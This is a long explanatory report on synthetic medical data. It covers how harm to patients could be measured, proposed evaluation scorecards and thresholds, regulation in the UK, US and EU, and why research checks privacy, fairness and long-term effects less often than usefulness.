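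Researchers could test synthetic data by running two models side by side in a trial designed like VALIDATE, which is not itself a test of synthetic data. A silent trial, in which doctors don't see the predictions, would show which model makes more mistakes on new patients, but not whether doctors would have noticed them. A study of patients' outcomes therefore also needs a stage in which doctors see the predictions.

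### What a long-term study would measure

A long-term study could start with two versions of one diagnostic model, one trained only on real data and the other partly or wholly on synthetic data. Both would run on every new patient without affecting care. If neither was clearly unsafe, researchers could then randomly assign each hospital one version and follow patients for several years, including after each retraining.

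**Missed diagnoses by subgroup** are the most important outcome, and measuring them requires very large numbers of patients. Suppose the real-data version finds 90% of sick patients, the other version finds 87%, and the two disagree on 9% of sick patients. The study needs about 780 sick patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 2% of the people tested have the disease, the study must test 39,000 people, or 780,000 to detect the same difference in a subgroup that makes up 5% of patients. A hospital group that tests 50,000 people a year would need more than 15 years to test 780,000. Detecting a gap of 10 percentage points in that subgroup would take about 123,000 people, or two and a half years, if the versions disagree on 16% of sick patients.

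The researchers also have to find the patients whom the model missed. Suppose 50 patients are sick and the model identifies 40 of them, a sensitivity of 80%. Of the ten it missed, four return to the same hospital and receive the correct diagnosis, while the others go elsewhere or never find out. The hospital's records then contain 44 sick patients, and the sensitivity appears to be 91%. The model may therefore seem to work better than it does for a group whose members often change hospitals or cannot afford to return. Linking the records to a national disease registry would help. Examining a random sample of patients whom the model classified as healthy would also help, but it is expensive and exposes healthy people to extra tests.

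**Performance drift after each retraining** is hard to separate from the effects of changes in patients, equipment or care. Suppose a model finds 88% of sick patients one year, and a retrained version finds 82% the next. If the hospital also runs the old version on the second year's patients and it finds 83%, those other changes caused 5 points of the drop and retraining caused 1. The hospital therefore needs to keep every old version, which the manufacturer may not allow. The study would also have to span several retrainings, because one is too few to reveal model collapse.

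When doctors act on a model's predictions, drift becomes harder to measure. If a model correctly predicts that a man will have a stroke without treatment, and his doctor prescribes a drug that prevents it, the record shows a warning but no stroke, which looks like a false alarm. A model retrained on such records may learn that patients like him are at low risk of stroke.

**The share of generated content in medical records** shows how much synthetic text a model retrained on those records has learned from. A hospital could save each AI draft and measure how much of it remains in the signed note, but it would have to start when it introduces the software. It would have no saved drafts for earlier notes or notes from other hospitals. Doctors also copy passages from one note to the next, so a generated sentence can spread unmarked.

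Programs that try to recognise generated text are a poor substitute. A program that detects 90% of generated notes and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 13.5% of all notes if 10% were generated, and 5% if none were. Even knowing the exact share of generated notes would not reveal what the drafts left out. The study would therefore also have to count rare findings in the notes and compare them with laboratory results or other records that no language model wrote.

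**A comparison group whose model was trained only on real data** is difficult to create because developers often turn to synthetic data when they have too few real patients. Comparison with a model trained on only those few patients would show whether adding synthetic patients helps, but testing whether synthetic patients can replace real ones would take a larger real dataset, which may not exist. The real data may also include notes drafted by AI scribes, and developers who start from a general-purpose model usually cannot find out what data it was trained on.

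The comparison also needs many hospitals. If doctors find 90% of cases with one model and 87% with the other, the study needs about 1,770 sick patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Patients at the same hospital tend to resemble each other and receive similar care, so each additional patient there adds less information. With 100 sick patients per hospital and a correlation of only 0.01 between them, each group needs about 3,500 sick patients from 35 hospitals.

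Researchers also could not ethically give half the hospitals a model that had missed many more patients than the other in the silent stage. They could randomise only if the difference was small or uncertain, and a trial needs more patients to detect a small difference.

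## What tests and rules apply before synthetic data is used in care?

In late 2026, none of the UK, the US or the EU had a binding pass mark for synthetic medical data. Developers who use such data in a medical device have to meet the ordinary rules on devices and patient privacy. The tests designed for synthetic data are still proposals, and nobody has shown that data that pass them are safe to use.

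### The scorecard's seven criteria

The best-known proposal, from FDA staff, is a standard document to accompany every synthetic dataset, described in *The Scorecard for Synthetic Medical Data Evaluation and Reporting* (Zamzmi, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024). They wanted more than similarity scores because synthetic mammograms can score well on such measures yet show several nipples, and synthetic chest X-rays can show a pacemaker in an impossible place. The journal version, *Scorecard for synthetic medical data evaluation* (Zamzmi, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2025), has the same seven criteria.

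| Criterion | What it covers | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Congruence | How closely the synthetic data match the real distribution | FID |
| Coverage | How much of the variety among real patients appears | Area or volume that the data points span |
| Constraint | Whether the data respect anatomical, biological and other limits | Share of records that break a limit |
| Completeness | Whether the data include everything the task needs | Share of required fields present |
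| Compliance | Privacy, file formats and legal requirements | Strength of the privacy protection |
| Comprehension | How clearly the documentation explains the generation process | Rating of its clarity |
| Consistency | Whether quality holds across subgroups and over time | Gap between the best and worst subgroup |

The card also has space for the dataset's origin and intended use, results on a specific task, expert ratings, known biases and a description of the real reference data. A developer using the Kaggle stroke and diabetes tables would have had nothing reliable to enter under origin.

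Zamzmi and colleagues want developers to check the data first, then test a model trained on them, and also have experts inspect samples. Checking the data can reveal a gap before anyone trains a model. Testing the trained model gives better evidence that the data are useful, but only for the task tested. Expert inspection can catch subtle faults that programs miss, but it is slow and subjective.

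The 2024 version lists regulators among the card's users and predicts that regulators will increasingly require such reports. The journal version contains neither statement. It proposes a framework and does not test any dataset.

### A filled-in card

Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fidelity*, also from the FDA, turned the scorecard into free software and filled in a card for synthetic microscope images of stained tissue. They compared 160 synthetic images with 16 real ones, which contained about 10,000 cell nuclei. In shortened form, the card reads:

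| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Congruence | Generally strong match |
| Coverage | Generally good |
| Constraint | About 1% to 5% of values outside the real range, depending on the feature |
| Completeness | 56% of expected information fields filled, compared with 88% for the real images |
| Consistency | Average age at diagnosis varied more between subgroups than in the real data |
| Comprehension | Checklist of six topics, including source data, generation method and intended use |
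| Compliance | Not measured |

The card shows that 44% of the information accompanying the images is missing, so a researcher might be unable to check results by age or type of tumour. An image score would not show this fault, because the images look similar to real ones.

The good similarity results are partly due to how the synthetic images were made. The generator made ten images from each of the 16 real ones, building each around the outlines of the nuclei in the real image. Kahaki and colleagues then compared the synthetic images with the same 16. The results are also limited because 16 images cannot represent the variety of human tumours.

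The constraint result is also a weak measure of medical errors. The software counts a violation when a feature such as average brightness falls outside the range in the real images. The check can therefore reject an unusual but possible tissue sample and accept an impossible structure of ordinary brightness. Kahaki and colleagues also define an overall rate, which is the share of images that break at least one limit. This rate can be much higher than the rate for each feature. If five features each had a violation rate of 3% and the violations were unrelated, about 14% of the images would break at least one limit.

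The software covers less than the original proposal in two other ways. It leaves compliance, including privacy, to whoever supplies the dataset. It also defines consistency as whether the information is equally complete across subgroups, whereas Zamzmi and colleagues wanted to compare every kind of quality between subgroups. A generator that draws tumours badly in one ethnic group could still pass the narrower check.

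### Does a good score predict safe use?

Kahaki and colleagues state that their results do not establish clinical validity or suitability for any particular use. They say they are still studying how the scores given to synthetic data relate to the performance of models trained on it.

Their other examples show how much a score depends on the chosen features. They compared 1,000 simulated CT scans of the head's arteries with real scans using only average brightness, and the similarity was 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. All the simulated scans came from variations on one digital model of a head, so they covered a very narrow range of brightness. Average brightness cannot show whether the arteries have realistic shapes, which a developer testing a program that traces arteries would want to know.

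For mammograms, the researchers measured overlap using features from a general-purpose image network. Images from a generator trained on Swedish women's mammograms had an overlap of 0.76 with real American mammograms, where 1 is complete overlap, compared with 0.41 for a generator trained on Vietnamese women's mammograms. This could reflect differences between the populations, but the generators also differed in type, as one was a diffusion model and the other a GAN.

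There is no agreed cut-off for a good score. In an example based on an imagined reference dataset, Zamzmi and colleagues treat coverage of 80% or more as good and anything below 70% as low, but they add that these limits would vary with the clinical task. Kahaki and colleagues set no pass marks and keep the measures separate, because the meaning of a score depends on the type of image, the features and the intended use.

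The card's scores may be only weakly linked to safety. Wu and colleagues found that StyleGAN3 versions with better FIDs, one of the card's suggested measures of congruence, tended to produce worse glaucoma classifiers. The other criteria might detect problems that the FID misses. To find out, researchers would have to fill in cards for many datasets, train a model on each and compare the scores with the models' sensitivity on real patients.

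### "Synthetic trust" and its three thresholds

Koul and colleagues use the term "synthetic trust" for unwarranted confidence in AI models trained on synthetic data. It arises when people assume the data preserve the clinical validity and diversity of a real population. A table of 100,000 synthetic patients looks comprehensive even if the generator learned from 500 people. They also attribute synthetic trust to automation bias, the tendency to prefer a computer's answer to human judgement, and confirmation bias, which makes people more likely to accept data that fit their expectations.

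They propose measuring whether trust is justified against three criteria, each with an example of a limit:

- The synthetic data diverge from the real distribution by at most 10%.
- Sensitivity in under-represented subgroups drops by at most 5%.
- The risk of re-identifying a patient is at most 1%.

Koul and colleagues do not derive these numbers from patients' outcomes or cite a study that does. The consequences of losing five percentage points of sensitivity depend heavily on the disease. If a million people take a test and 2% have the disease, that loss means 1,000 more missed patients. That might be tolerable for a mild rash that a doctor will see again, but not for a cancer that is curable only when found early.

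The limit on divergence is also hard to apply because Koul and colleagues do not say how to calculate it. One measure they recommend, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, has no upper limit, so it is not naturally a percentage. The total variation distance for a single column would stay far below the limit even if a generator omitted a rare disease. Across all columns at once, the same distance would probably be close to 100% for most detailed tables, since El Emam's team found that nearly all synthetic records match no real patient.

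The 1% limit on re-identification could apply to the average patient or to the most exposed one. If the average risk across 5,000 patients is 1%, an outsider could still be able to identify 50 of them with certainty. Koul and colleagues also suggest a k-anonymity of at least 5, which means that each record shares its identifying traits, such as age and postcode, with at least four others. An outsider who knows that a person is in a table of real data with this protection can have a one in five chance of picking the right record. Lowering everyone's risk to 1% would take groups of 100.

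Koul and colleagues also suggest having clinicians search for implausible records, reporting the ratio of synthetic to real patients, and automatically rejecting predictions that rely mostly on synthetic features. They want developers to report how much of a diagnosis rests on synthetic training samples, for example 70%, but the method they cite measures the influence of a patient's features, such as age or blood pressure, not of training records. They do not test any of these safeguards.

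### How many patients a subgroup check needs

The sensitivity limit is the easiest of the three to interpret, but it takes a lot of patients to check. Suppose a model finds about 85% of sick patients in a subgroup. The number of sick patients needed to estimate this to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, is

1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 196

If 2% of people in the subgroup have the disease, researchers have to test 196/0.02 = 9,800 people. Ten separate subgroups would take 98,000.

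Even 196 sick patients are too few to judge a five-point drop in sensitivity reliably. If a model was supposed to reach 85% sensitivity and scores 82% in the test, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 77% to 87%, or from eight points below the expected figure to two points above it.

Testing two versions on the same patients, as in a silent trial, is more precise. Suppose the versions trained with and without synthetic data are equally sensitive but disagree on 10% of sick patients. The study then needs about 314 sick patients, or 15,700 people at 2% prevalence, to have an 80% chance of showing that the synthetic data did not lower sensitivity by five percentage points or more. Each subgroup again needs this many people.

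Developers most want synthetic data for small subgroups, where hospitals often cannot supply enough sick patients for this test. In a group with 20 sick patients, missing one more lowers the measured sensitivity by five points, so meeting the 5% limit there would show little. If the limit is relative, it allows sensitivity to fall only 4.25 points from 85%, and even the simple estimate then requires about 270 sick patients.

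### Binding rules and advice

Most official documents that discuss synthetic medical data are advice or research. General rules still apply to synthetic data in health care, but Baschet and colleagues report that there is no clear legislation specifically for it and no harmonised criteria for accepting synthetic patients as evidence about medical products.

| Place | Binding rules that can apply | Advice and proposals |
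|---|---|---|
| UK | Medical Devices Regulations 2002; data protection law | Report by an expert group for the medicines regulator; NHS advice on re-identification |
| US | Device, health privacy and anti-discrimination law | FDA staff's scorecard; FDA's catalogue of research tools |
| EU | AI Act; Medical Device Regulation; General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR); European Health Data Space | Researchers' proposed checklists and conditions for release |

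According to *Generative Modeling for Physiological Signals* (2026), existing device rules do not prohibit synthetic data, but the evidence they require depends on how the data are used. For example, a developer may use synthetic heart traces for early comparisons between models but still need stronger evidence that the final model works on patients.

### The UK

*Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device* (Reich, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed advice. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and devices in the UK, convened the expert group behind the report with the PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank at the University of Cambridge. The report states that it is not official MHRA guidance, and the PHG Foundation's *Synthetic data in health-related research* describes the report's ideas as preliminary.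 The advice covers tables used to develop devices that predict risk or support clinical decisions, and excludes images and free text.

Reich and colleagues distinguish four levels of reliance on synthetic data:

1. The data supplement an already large real dataset.
2. They fill gaps alongside expert knowledge or models of how the body works.
3. They enlarge a limited real dataset.
4. They are the main evidence, with no further real data or expert adjustment.

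A developer who trained a stroke calculator only on the 50,000 records that GPT-4o generated would be at the fourth level. Reich and colleagues advise relying less on synthetic data as the risk of a device rises, and they think evidence for a regulator should rarely be purely synthetic. They call testing on unseen real data the gold standard but would allow a synthetic test set if the manufacturer can justify it. That justification would have to address results like those of Peng and colleagues' pneumonia classifier, which did far better on synthetic X-rays than on real ones.

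The report lists questions for manufacturers, such as whether the source data represent the intended patients and how the manufacturer has guarded against model collapse. It sets no numerical limits.

It also recommends prioritizing fidelity over privacy measures such as differential privacy when generating data for devices. Manufacturers would protect patients by restricting access to the data. This avoids the loss of accuracy that added noise can cause, but the dataset may be unsafe to publish. A hospital that wants accurate data for a device and public data for other researchers may have to make two datasets.

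The binding rules apply mainly after approval. The Medical Devices Regulations require manufacturers to monitor their devices in use, and Reich and colleagues encourage them to collect performance data over the five years before a device needs recertification. A manufacturer whose device assesses 2,000 people a year from a particular subgroup would need almost five years to reach the 9,800 in the earlier example.

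NHS advice also recommends assessing whether someone could re-identify patients from synthetic data, including through membership tests. Privacy regulators have not settled what counts as safe. *Protecting patient privacy in tabular synthetic health data* compares guidance from the UK, Singapore and South Korea, and finds that all three let synthetic data count as non-personal under certain conditions. Researchers are still studying which exact measures and thresholds to use, so Koul and colleagues' 1% figure is not an official standard.

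The UK's rules may change. The MHRA's *Regulation of AI in Healthcare information and questions* describes a national commission that will advise the agency on a new framework for AI in health care.

### The United States

The FDA mostly treats synthetic data as a subject of research. Its *Addressing the Limitations of Medical Data in AI* describes a programme to study the possibilities and limits of supplementing patient data with synthetic data. The programme's projects include simulated CT scans for assessing devices that detect bleeding in children's brains, and methods for evaluating synthetic data beyond similarity scores.

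These tools are not approved tests. The FDA states in its *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog* that it has not evaluated whether the listed tools suit any specific use, and that they do not replace recognised standards. Companies can ask the FDA for feedback before they submit a device. The scorecard has no official force either, and Kahaki and colleagues state that their findings may not represent the agency's position.

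Hendricks-Sturrup and Emmott (2025), in the Duke University policy brief *Synthetic Data Generation Using Generative AI to Support Biomedical Innovation*, suggest borrowing from an FDA draft on AI in decisions about drugs. A developer would state the question that the synthetic data should answer, assess the risk, then write and carry out a plan to establish that the data are credible. Hendricks-Sturrup and Emmott also advise repeating any finding on real data that the generator did not learn from. This is a stricter test than checking the finding against the original records, which could contain the same chance errors.

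Hendricks-Sturrup and Emmott note that the US has no national privacy standard covering every source of patient data. In their view, people harmed by synthetic data would have to rely on the courts and existing law, including Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care. Such a rule can apply after a model has harmed a group of patients, but it doesn't specify how developers should test a model beforehand.

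*Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research*, by Baschet and colleagues, reports that, as of 2025, regulators did not broadly trust synthetic data as stand-alone evidence for approval and required developers to confirm findings on real data. *A call for principle-based acceptance of synthetic patients* proposes that regulators accept synthetic patients who are adequate, appropriate and reliable for the intended use. This principle does not specify how much evidence is enough.

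### The European Union

The EU has the most binding rules that could affect synthetic data, though they were written to cover more than synthetic data. *Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS* links synthetic images to three of them. The AI Act sets requirements for data governance and transparency. The Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence that a device works for its intended purpose. The European Health Data Space (EHDS) governs the reuse of health data for research and other uses.

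The paper then proposes its own conditions, which are not law. Developers would release synthetic images widely only if simulated attacks did little better than guessing, tests found no memorisation, experts saw no systematic errors in anatomy, and gaps between subgroups stayed within preset limits. Otherwise they would treat the images as regulated patient data and restrict access. If the evidence for a device included synthetic images, the manufacturer would disclose their share of it and test the device at other sites.

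It is still unclear when synthetic data become anonymous enough to fall outside the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It is also unclear how closely authorities will examine synthetic training data under the AI Act, whose duties for high-risk medical AI are still emerging. In *Rethinking Trust in Synthetic Health Data*, Declerck, Kalra and colleagues (2026) report that ethics boards and hospitals decide case by case and often interpret the rules cautiously, especially for rare diseases.

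### What the European projects found

Declerck and colleagues draw on seven EU-funded projects on diseases from prostate cancer to sepsis in children. The projects have begun to produce public platforms, libraries for comparing generators, and ways to check synthetic data across hospitals without pooling patient records. SYNTHIA focuses on comparing and validating generation methods in different areas of medicine, and SYNTHEMA works on rare blood diseases.

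These projects have not produced a shared standard. They measure fidelity, usefulness and privacy but differ in how they balance them. Declerck and colleagues want developers to state each dataset's purpose and judge the dataset by it, since data for teaching can be less accurate than data for testing a hypothesis.

They also object that evaluation often starts too late. Before any records reach a generator, staff select variables, translate local codes into common ones and sometimes exclude small groups of patients. Comparing the synthetic data with the prepared table cannot reveal what was lost in these steps, as with the rare diagnoses that Achterberg and colleagues left out. Several of the projects required considerable effort to align hospitals' codes for laboratory tests, and differences can remain even after hospitals adopt the same data model.

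The review is a viewpoint based on workshops, project documents and discussions held during the projects. It does not measure how often each problem occurred or test whether better documentation makes synthetic data safer.

*Synthetic Data in Healthcare* (Yalic, 2025), a white paper from a working group of the European association BDVA, identifies similar gaps. It calls for shared benchmarks, clearer law and "sandboxes", which are supervised settings where developers can try new methods. Sofia Tsekeridou, one of its editors, also co-wrote the review of the seven projects, so the two sources are not independent.

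SYNTHEMA presented four years of work at a symposium in Padua on 3 November 2026. Its researchers had generated synthetic MRI scans and synthetic patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and sickle cell disease, and had built a network for computing on data held at different hospitals. They also discussed clinical validation and privacy tests, but the published account of the event (SYNTHEMA, 2026) gives no figures for these tests. It concludes that research and validation are still needed to make synthetic data representative, clinically useful and adequately protected.

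## Why is harm studied less than benefit?

There are no binding tests for synthetic medical data, so researchers mostly decide for themselves what to check. Most check whether the data resemble real records or help train a model. Far fewer look for privacy leaks or for worse results in some groups of patients. Of the several explanations researchers have proposed, the one that fits the evidence best is that researchers presenting a new generator need to show that its data are useful, but journals and regulators rarely require proof that the data are safe.

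### What researchers measured

Kaabachi and colleagues reviewed 73 studies, published between 2018 and July 2024, that generated synthetic tables of health data. Seventy measured utility. Sixty-seven gave privacy as a purpose, but only 31 of those (46%) tested it. A diagram in the paper shows 27 (40%) instead, so the exact share is uncertain, but both figures are below half. According to the diagram, 34 had neither a test nor a mathematical guarantee such as differential privacy.

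Fairness received even less attention than privacy. Counting each use of a measure separately, Kaabachi and colleagues found 153 uses of general similarity measures, 63 of measures for a specific task, 37 of privacy measures and 3 of fairness measures.

They also conclude that the studies that did test privacy often underestimated the risk, because most relied on similarity measures. They did not run attacks on the datasets, so this conclusion rests on other researchers' experiments. Yao and colleagues' work supports it, because they found that data can pass distance tests and still leak private information.

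Other reviews found similar gaps. *Critical Challenges and Guidelines in Evaluating Synthetic Tabular Data* (Nafis, Esnaola and colleagues, 2025) reviews ten years of studies on health tables and time series. *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers biomedical data, mostly text. *Translation readiness of model-based synthetic tabular data in healthcare* (Castagno, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) examines only studies that applied synthetic tables to a clinical problem. The table compares their counts with those of Miletic and Sariyar, who reviewed health data collected over time.

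| Review | Studies | Similarity or performance | Checks for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaabachi and colleagues | 73 | 96% measured utility | Privacy: 40% to 46% of studies with a privacy aim |
| Miletic and Sariyar | 115 | 96% compared descriptive statistics, 86% tested prediction | Privacy: 30%; clinical realism: 56% |
| Nafis and colleagues | 134 | 93% used quantitative measures | Review by experts in the field: 7% |
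| Rao and colleagues | 59 | 93% used the data for a specific task | Privacy: 20% |
| Castagno and colleagues | 37 | All reported measurable results | Formal privacy model: 24%; fairness: 16% |

The figures for clinical realism and expert review differ so much because they measure different things. Miletic and Sariyar included any structured check of plausibility, such as comparing survival curves, while Nafis and colleagues counted only expert judgements. By Miletic and Sariyar's count, more than half of the studies assessed clinical realism, though they describe the attention to it as limited, and researchers neglect it less than privacy or fairness.

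Rao and colleagues state that 44.1% of their studies included human evaluation, but that is probably the share that did not. Their table marks people as involved in generating or evaluating the data in 33 of the 59 studies (56%), which leaves 44.1% without any human involvement.

### What the counts leave out

The counts depend on how the reviewers chose their studies. Kaabachi and colleagues searched for papers with words such as "privacy", "utility" or "evaluation" in the title or abstract, and excluded 11 reports that contained no evaluation. Testing is therefore probably rarer across the field than in their sample. Castagno and colleagues excluded papers that dealt only with privacy, so their figures describe everyday clinical applications, not all research on harm. Medical researchers seldom use the strong privacy attacks that computer scientists have developed.

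A missing privacy test is not always a fault. Only 4 of the 59 studies in Rao and colleagues' review gave privacy as their purpose, and about three-quarters generated data by prompting a language model. If the prompt contains no real records, the synthetic data may not expose any hospital's patients. A hospital that uses synthetic patients to train a model and then deletes them also has less to test than one that publishes them, though the trained model could still leak information. Castagno and colleagues found that few studies made clear whether they planned to release their data. The figure from Kaabachi and colleagues is the strongest criticism because it covers studies that claimed to protect privacy.

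Researchers have hardly studied benefits to patients either. Castagno and colleagues found no randomised trial among their 37 studies, and 34 of the 37 tested their results only on data from the original source. Among the 500 records they screened, they found no study that retested a published synthetic dataset on new patients or in another real setting. Venerito, Morrone and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic data in rheumatology*, include one randomised trial among their 228 studies. It found that a decision aid for knee arthritis based on digital twins, which are computer models of individual patients, improved decisions and patients' experience. The trial did not compare diagnostic models trained on synthetic data with models trained on real data.

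The imbalance is therefore mainly between results researchers can calculate from stored data and results that require following patients. But this does not explain the lack of privacy and fairness tests, which also use stored data.

### Scarce and hidden real data

Researchers often turn to synthetic data because they have few real patients, so they also have little real data to check it against. Venerito and colleagues see this as a bottleneck in rheumatology, where many diseases are uncommon. Only 13 of their 228 studies concerned rheumatic diseases, and 2 of those 13 formally tested privacy. Susser, Schiff and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Health Data*, likewise note that a rare condition may have too few measurements to build a benchmark.

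Suppose a clinic has 40 patients with a rare disease. If it sets 20 aside for testing, it halves the data available to train the generator, and those 20 may still not include anyone with an uncommon complication.

Scarcity of real patient data explains much less outside rare diseases. About 65% of the studies that Nafis and colleagues reviewed used public datasets of real patients, so other researchers could have made comparisons too. Several of the studies in Castagno and colleagues' review had tens of thousands of real patients. Anyone who trains a generator on real records has those records, at least during training, and can use them for basic privacy tests.

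Researchers who receive a finished synthetic dataset cannot check it against the original patients' data. El Emam and colleagues list synthetic datasets that health bodies in the US, the UK, the Netherlands, France and South Korea have made available to researchers. The organisation that holds the real data judges the utility of the synthetic version before sharing it, but cannot foresee every analysis researchers will run. This helps to explain why errors go unnoticed after release, but not why so many developers skip privacy tests beforehand.

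### Competing measures and self-evaluation

Researchers also lack agreed measures. Kaabachi and colleagues found 49 names for measures of utility and fairness and 22 for measures of privacy. Many of these names were equivalent, and merging them left 17 methods for utility and 5 for privacy. In a guide to evaluating synthetic tables, Islam, Epiphaniou and colleagues report that researchers often pick measures ad hoc, without a clear justification.

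Privacy tests pose a further difficulty because their results depend on the attacker they assume. An attacker who knows only a patient's age and town can infer less than one who has the patient's full record and a copy of the generator. Miletic and Sariyar report that studies rarely specify what the attacker knows or is trying to find out.

But disagreement alone cannot explain the gap. Researchers have no agreed way to measure utility either, yet nearly all of them measure it.

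Developers also tend to evaluate their own generators. *A Review of Privacy Metrics for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) describes 17 privacy measures and points out that they share the assumptions of the generators they were designed to assess. For example, if a developer builds a generator that never places a synthetic patient too close to a real one, and then measures privacy by that distance, the generator will pass by design, even if it reveals a very rare diagnosis.

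This circularity probably affects only a minority of studies, since 89% of those in Nafis and colleagues' review relied on existing measures. But developers can still choose the existing measures that suit them. Commercial interests may add to the problem, as several studies of synthetic data have authors with a stake in companies that sell it.

Developers have also produced some of the strongest criticism. Mihaela van der Schaar helped create DECAF, a GAN intended to produce fair data, and co-wrote *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*. She also co-wrote Castagno and colleagues' review and a *Lancet Digital Health* article that, according to the University of Cambridge, urges policymakers to act on the governance of synthetic data. El Emam's team, which develops generators, carried out the largest count of hallucinated records. Few outsiders repeat developers' tests, and this is a bigger problem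 than developers ignoring harm.

Studies of synthetic medical data are often impossible to repeat. Only about a quarter of the studies in Nafis and colleagues' review used public data and also published their code. For the rest, an outsider cannot rerun the generator to check whether it leaks patient data or leaves out a group of patients.

### What journals require and reward

Miletic and Sariyar suggest that academic incentives favour new methods and that researchers are reluctant to publish negative results. They offer this as a likely cause but do not measure it. If they are right, a researcher gains more from a new generator with a slightly higher AUROC than from showing that an existing one leaks.

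Many researchers may also believe that privacy tests are unnecessary. Kaabachi and colleagues found that most studies used synthetic data as they were, assuming that the data protected patients. Miletic and Sariyar call this assumption misleading, especially for long medical histories, because the sequence of events can identify someone even without a name.

External rules do little to correct the assumption. According to Miletic and Sariyar, journals and regulators often encourage researchers to remove identifying details but rarely require differential privacy for synthetic data. Neither US health privacy law nor the EU's GDPR requires a specific technical guarantee. About 6% of the studies they reviewed used differential privacy, and some of those did not report ε, which readers need to judge how strong the protection is.

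Where researchers publish and which datasets they use narrow the research further. Nafis and colleagues found that most articles appeared in technical journals and conferences, and that the most popular data sources were the intensive-care databases MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. Both come from one Boston hospital, so tests on them cannot show what a generator does to groups of patients who are rare there. Kaggle's badges and rankings similarly reward popular datasets, whatever their origin.

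Miletic and Sariyar propose a checklist for privacy tests. Researchers would state what the attacker knows and wants to learn, describe the simulated attack, say whether they set aside real patients' records, and report the uncertainty of the results. Castagno and colleagues offer a broader checklist, TRUST-SD, which they describe as preliminary. Researchers don't have to follow either checklist unless journals require it. Comparing studies from before and after a journal starts to require such a checklist would be a good test of the explanation.

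### Long studies in a young field

Long-term effects are the hardest to study because even a hospital group may need more than ten years to detect a small rise in missed diagnoses within one subgroup. The people who build generators are often not the ones who could run such a study. Miletic and Sariyar found that most of the studies they examined evaluated generators offline or without affecting care, and attributed this to the usual division of labour between developers and clinical researchers.

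Researchers have also had little time to study harm. Of the 37 studies in Castagno and colleagues' review, 33 appeared in 2023 or later. A five-year patient study that began with one of these recent datasets could not have finished yet.

Time and cost are a good explanation for the lack of evidence on patients' outcomes but a poor one for the lack of fairness tests. A researcher who has already calculated a model's AUROC on real patients can calculate it separately for women and men in minutes if the data include each patient's sex. Simpler privacy tests also take few resources, though the most thorough ones take many.

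### Synthetic data without ethics review

Some institutions do not require ethics review for research on synthetic data. Washington University in St. Louis has used the MDClone platform since 2018, which lets its researchers describe a group of patients and download synthetic records based on the university's research data. The university states that the records contain no protected health information, the US legal term for identifiable health data, and that "their use is not classified as human subject research".

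Synthetic data is meant to make research faster and easier. In Healthcare Innovation's *Washington University Informatics Researchers Describe Value of Synthetic Data*, Foraker, a researcher at the university, calls ethics approval a "regulatory hurdle" that users of the platform avoid. For example, they can look up how many sepsis cases the health system has had before planning a full study. El Emam and colleagues mention recent studies that needed no ethics approval because the data were considered to contain no patient information, and say this can greatly accelerate research.

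Critics object that synthetic data can leak information about real patients even if they contain no real patient's record. The PHG Foundation's *Synthetic health data, real regulatory challenge* describes a stricter approach that regulators are adopting, in which data generated from personal data count as personal until someone shows convincingly that they are anonymous. This is hard to show because, according to Baschet and colleagues, there is no robust and objective way to tell whether a synthetic dataset differs enough from the original to be anonymous.

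Washington University bases the exemption on the data being synthetic and on its own validation study. It says the synthetic data in that study produced the same results as the original data while maintaining privacy. But one study cannot cover every group of patients a researcher might later request, so testing each new dataset would give the exemption a firmer basis.

Another objection, raised in *Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS*, is that patients may never have agreed to the use of their records to generate synthetic data, train commercial models or share data across borders. Removing their names does not show whether they would have agreed.

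Synthetic data can also harm people whose records were never used. Susser and colleagues give the example of a life insurer that raises someone's premium because it wrongly believes the person resembles people who developed a dangerous condition. A privacy test would not detect this harm, because it comes from a conclusion about a group.

Susser and colleagues are nevertheless cautious about requiring review. It is unclear whether creating or using synthetic data falls under the Common Rule, the US regulation on research with human subjects, so an ethics committee that intervened might exceed its authority. Members would need training to judge the data, and reviewing it might not be a good use of their time.

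The University of Washington in Seattle, which is unrelated to the university in St. Louis, now requires review of some previously exempt AI research on de-identified records, because AI may make it possible to re-identify patients. The change does not specifically concern synthetic data, though the two kinds of data are similar.

More ethics review would not necessarily reveal more harm. *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), guidance from the World Health Organization (WHO), lists weaknesses of ethics committees, including that they examine research too early and that private companies may not submit their research at all. A committee that approves a generator will not see what happens when other researchers reuse the generator's data three years later. The reviews of published studies also do not show whether researchers who went through ethics review tested for harm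 more often than those who did not.

### Comparing synthetic data with the alternatives

Supporters of synthetic data argue that critics hold it to an unfair standard. Real records are also incomplete and biased, can contain impossible values, and may be unavailable. Susser and colleagues recommend that ethics committees learn about the risks and benefits of synthetic data compared with its alternatives.

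Instead of sharing synthetic data, a hospital could remove names from its records and blur details such as age and postcode. Kaabachi and colleagues note that doing this thoroughly to a table with many columns often damages it severely and can make it almost unusable. Synthetic data may then offer a better balance of privacy and usefulness, even if it leaks a little private information. The hospital can check by running the same privacy attack and the same analysis on both versions.

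Some feared harms have also turned out to be small. Hallucinated records barely affected prediction in El Emam's study, and Ortuño and colleagues found that models trained on synthetic diabetes patients predicted kidney disease almost as well as a model trained on real ones. In *Improving Clinical Validity in Synthetic Electronic Health Record Generation Using Best-of-N Sampling*, membership attacks had an AUROC of about 0.50 for every generation method, which is no better than guessing.

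These results are reassuring only for the uses tested. A few patients can be easy to identify even when the average AUROC is 0.50. The same study set a target of zero or more for the smallest distance between a synthetic record and a real one. Every dataset meets this target, including an exact copy of the original, because a distance cannot be negative.

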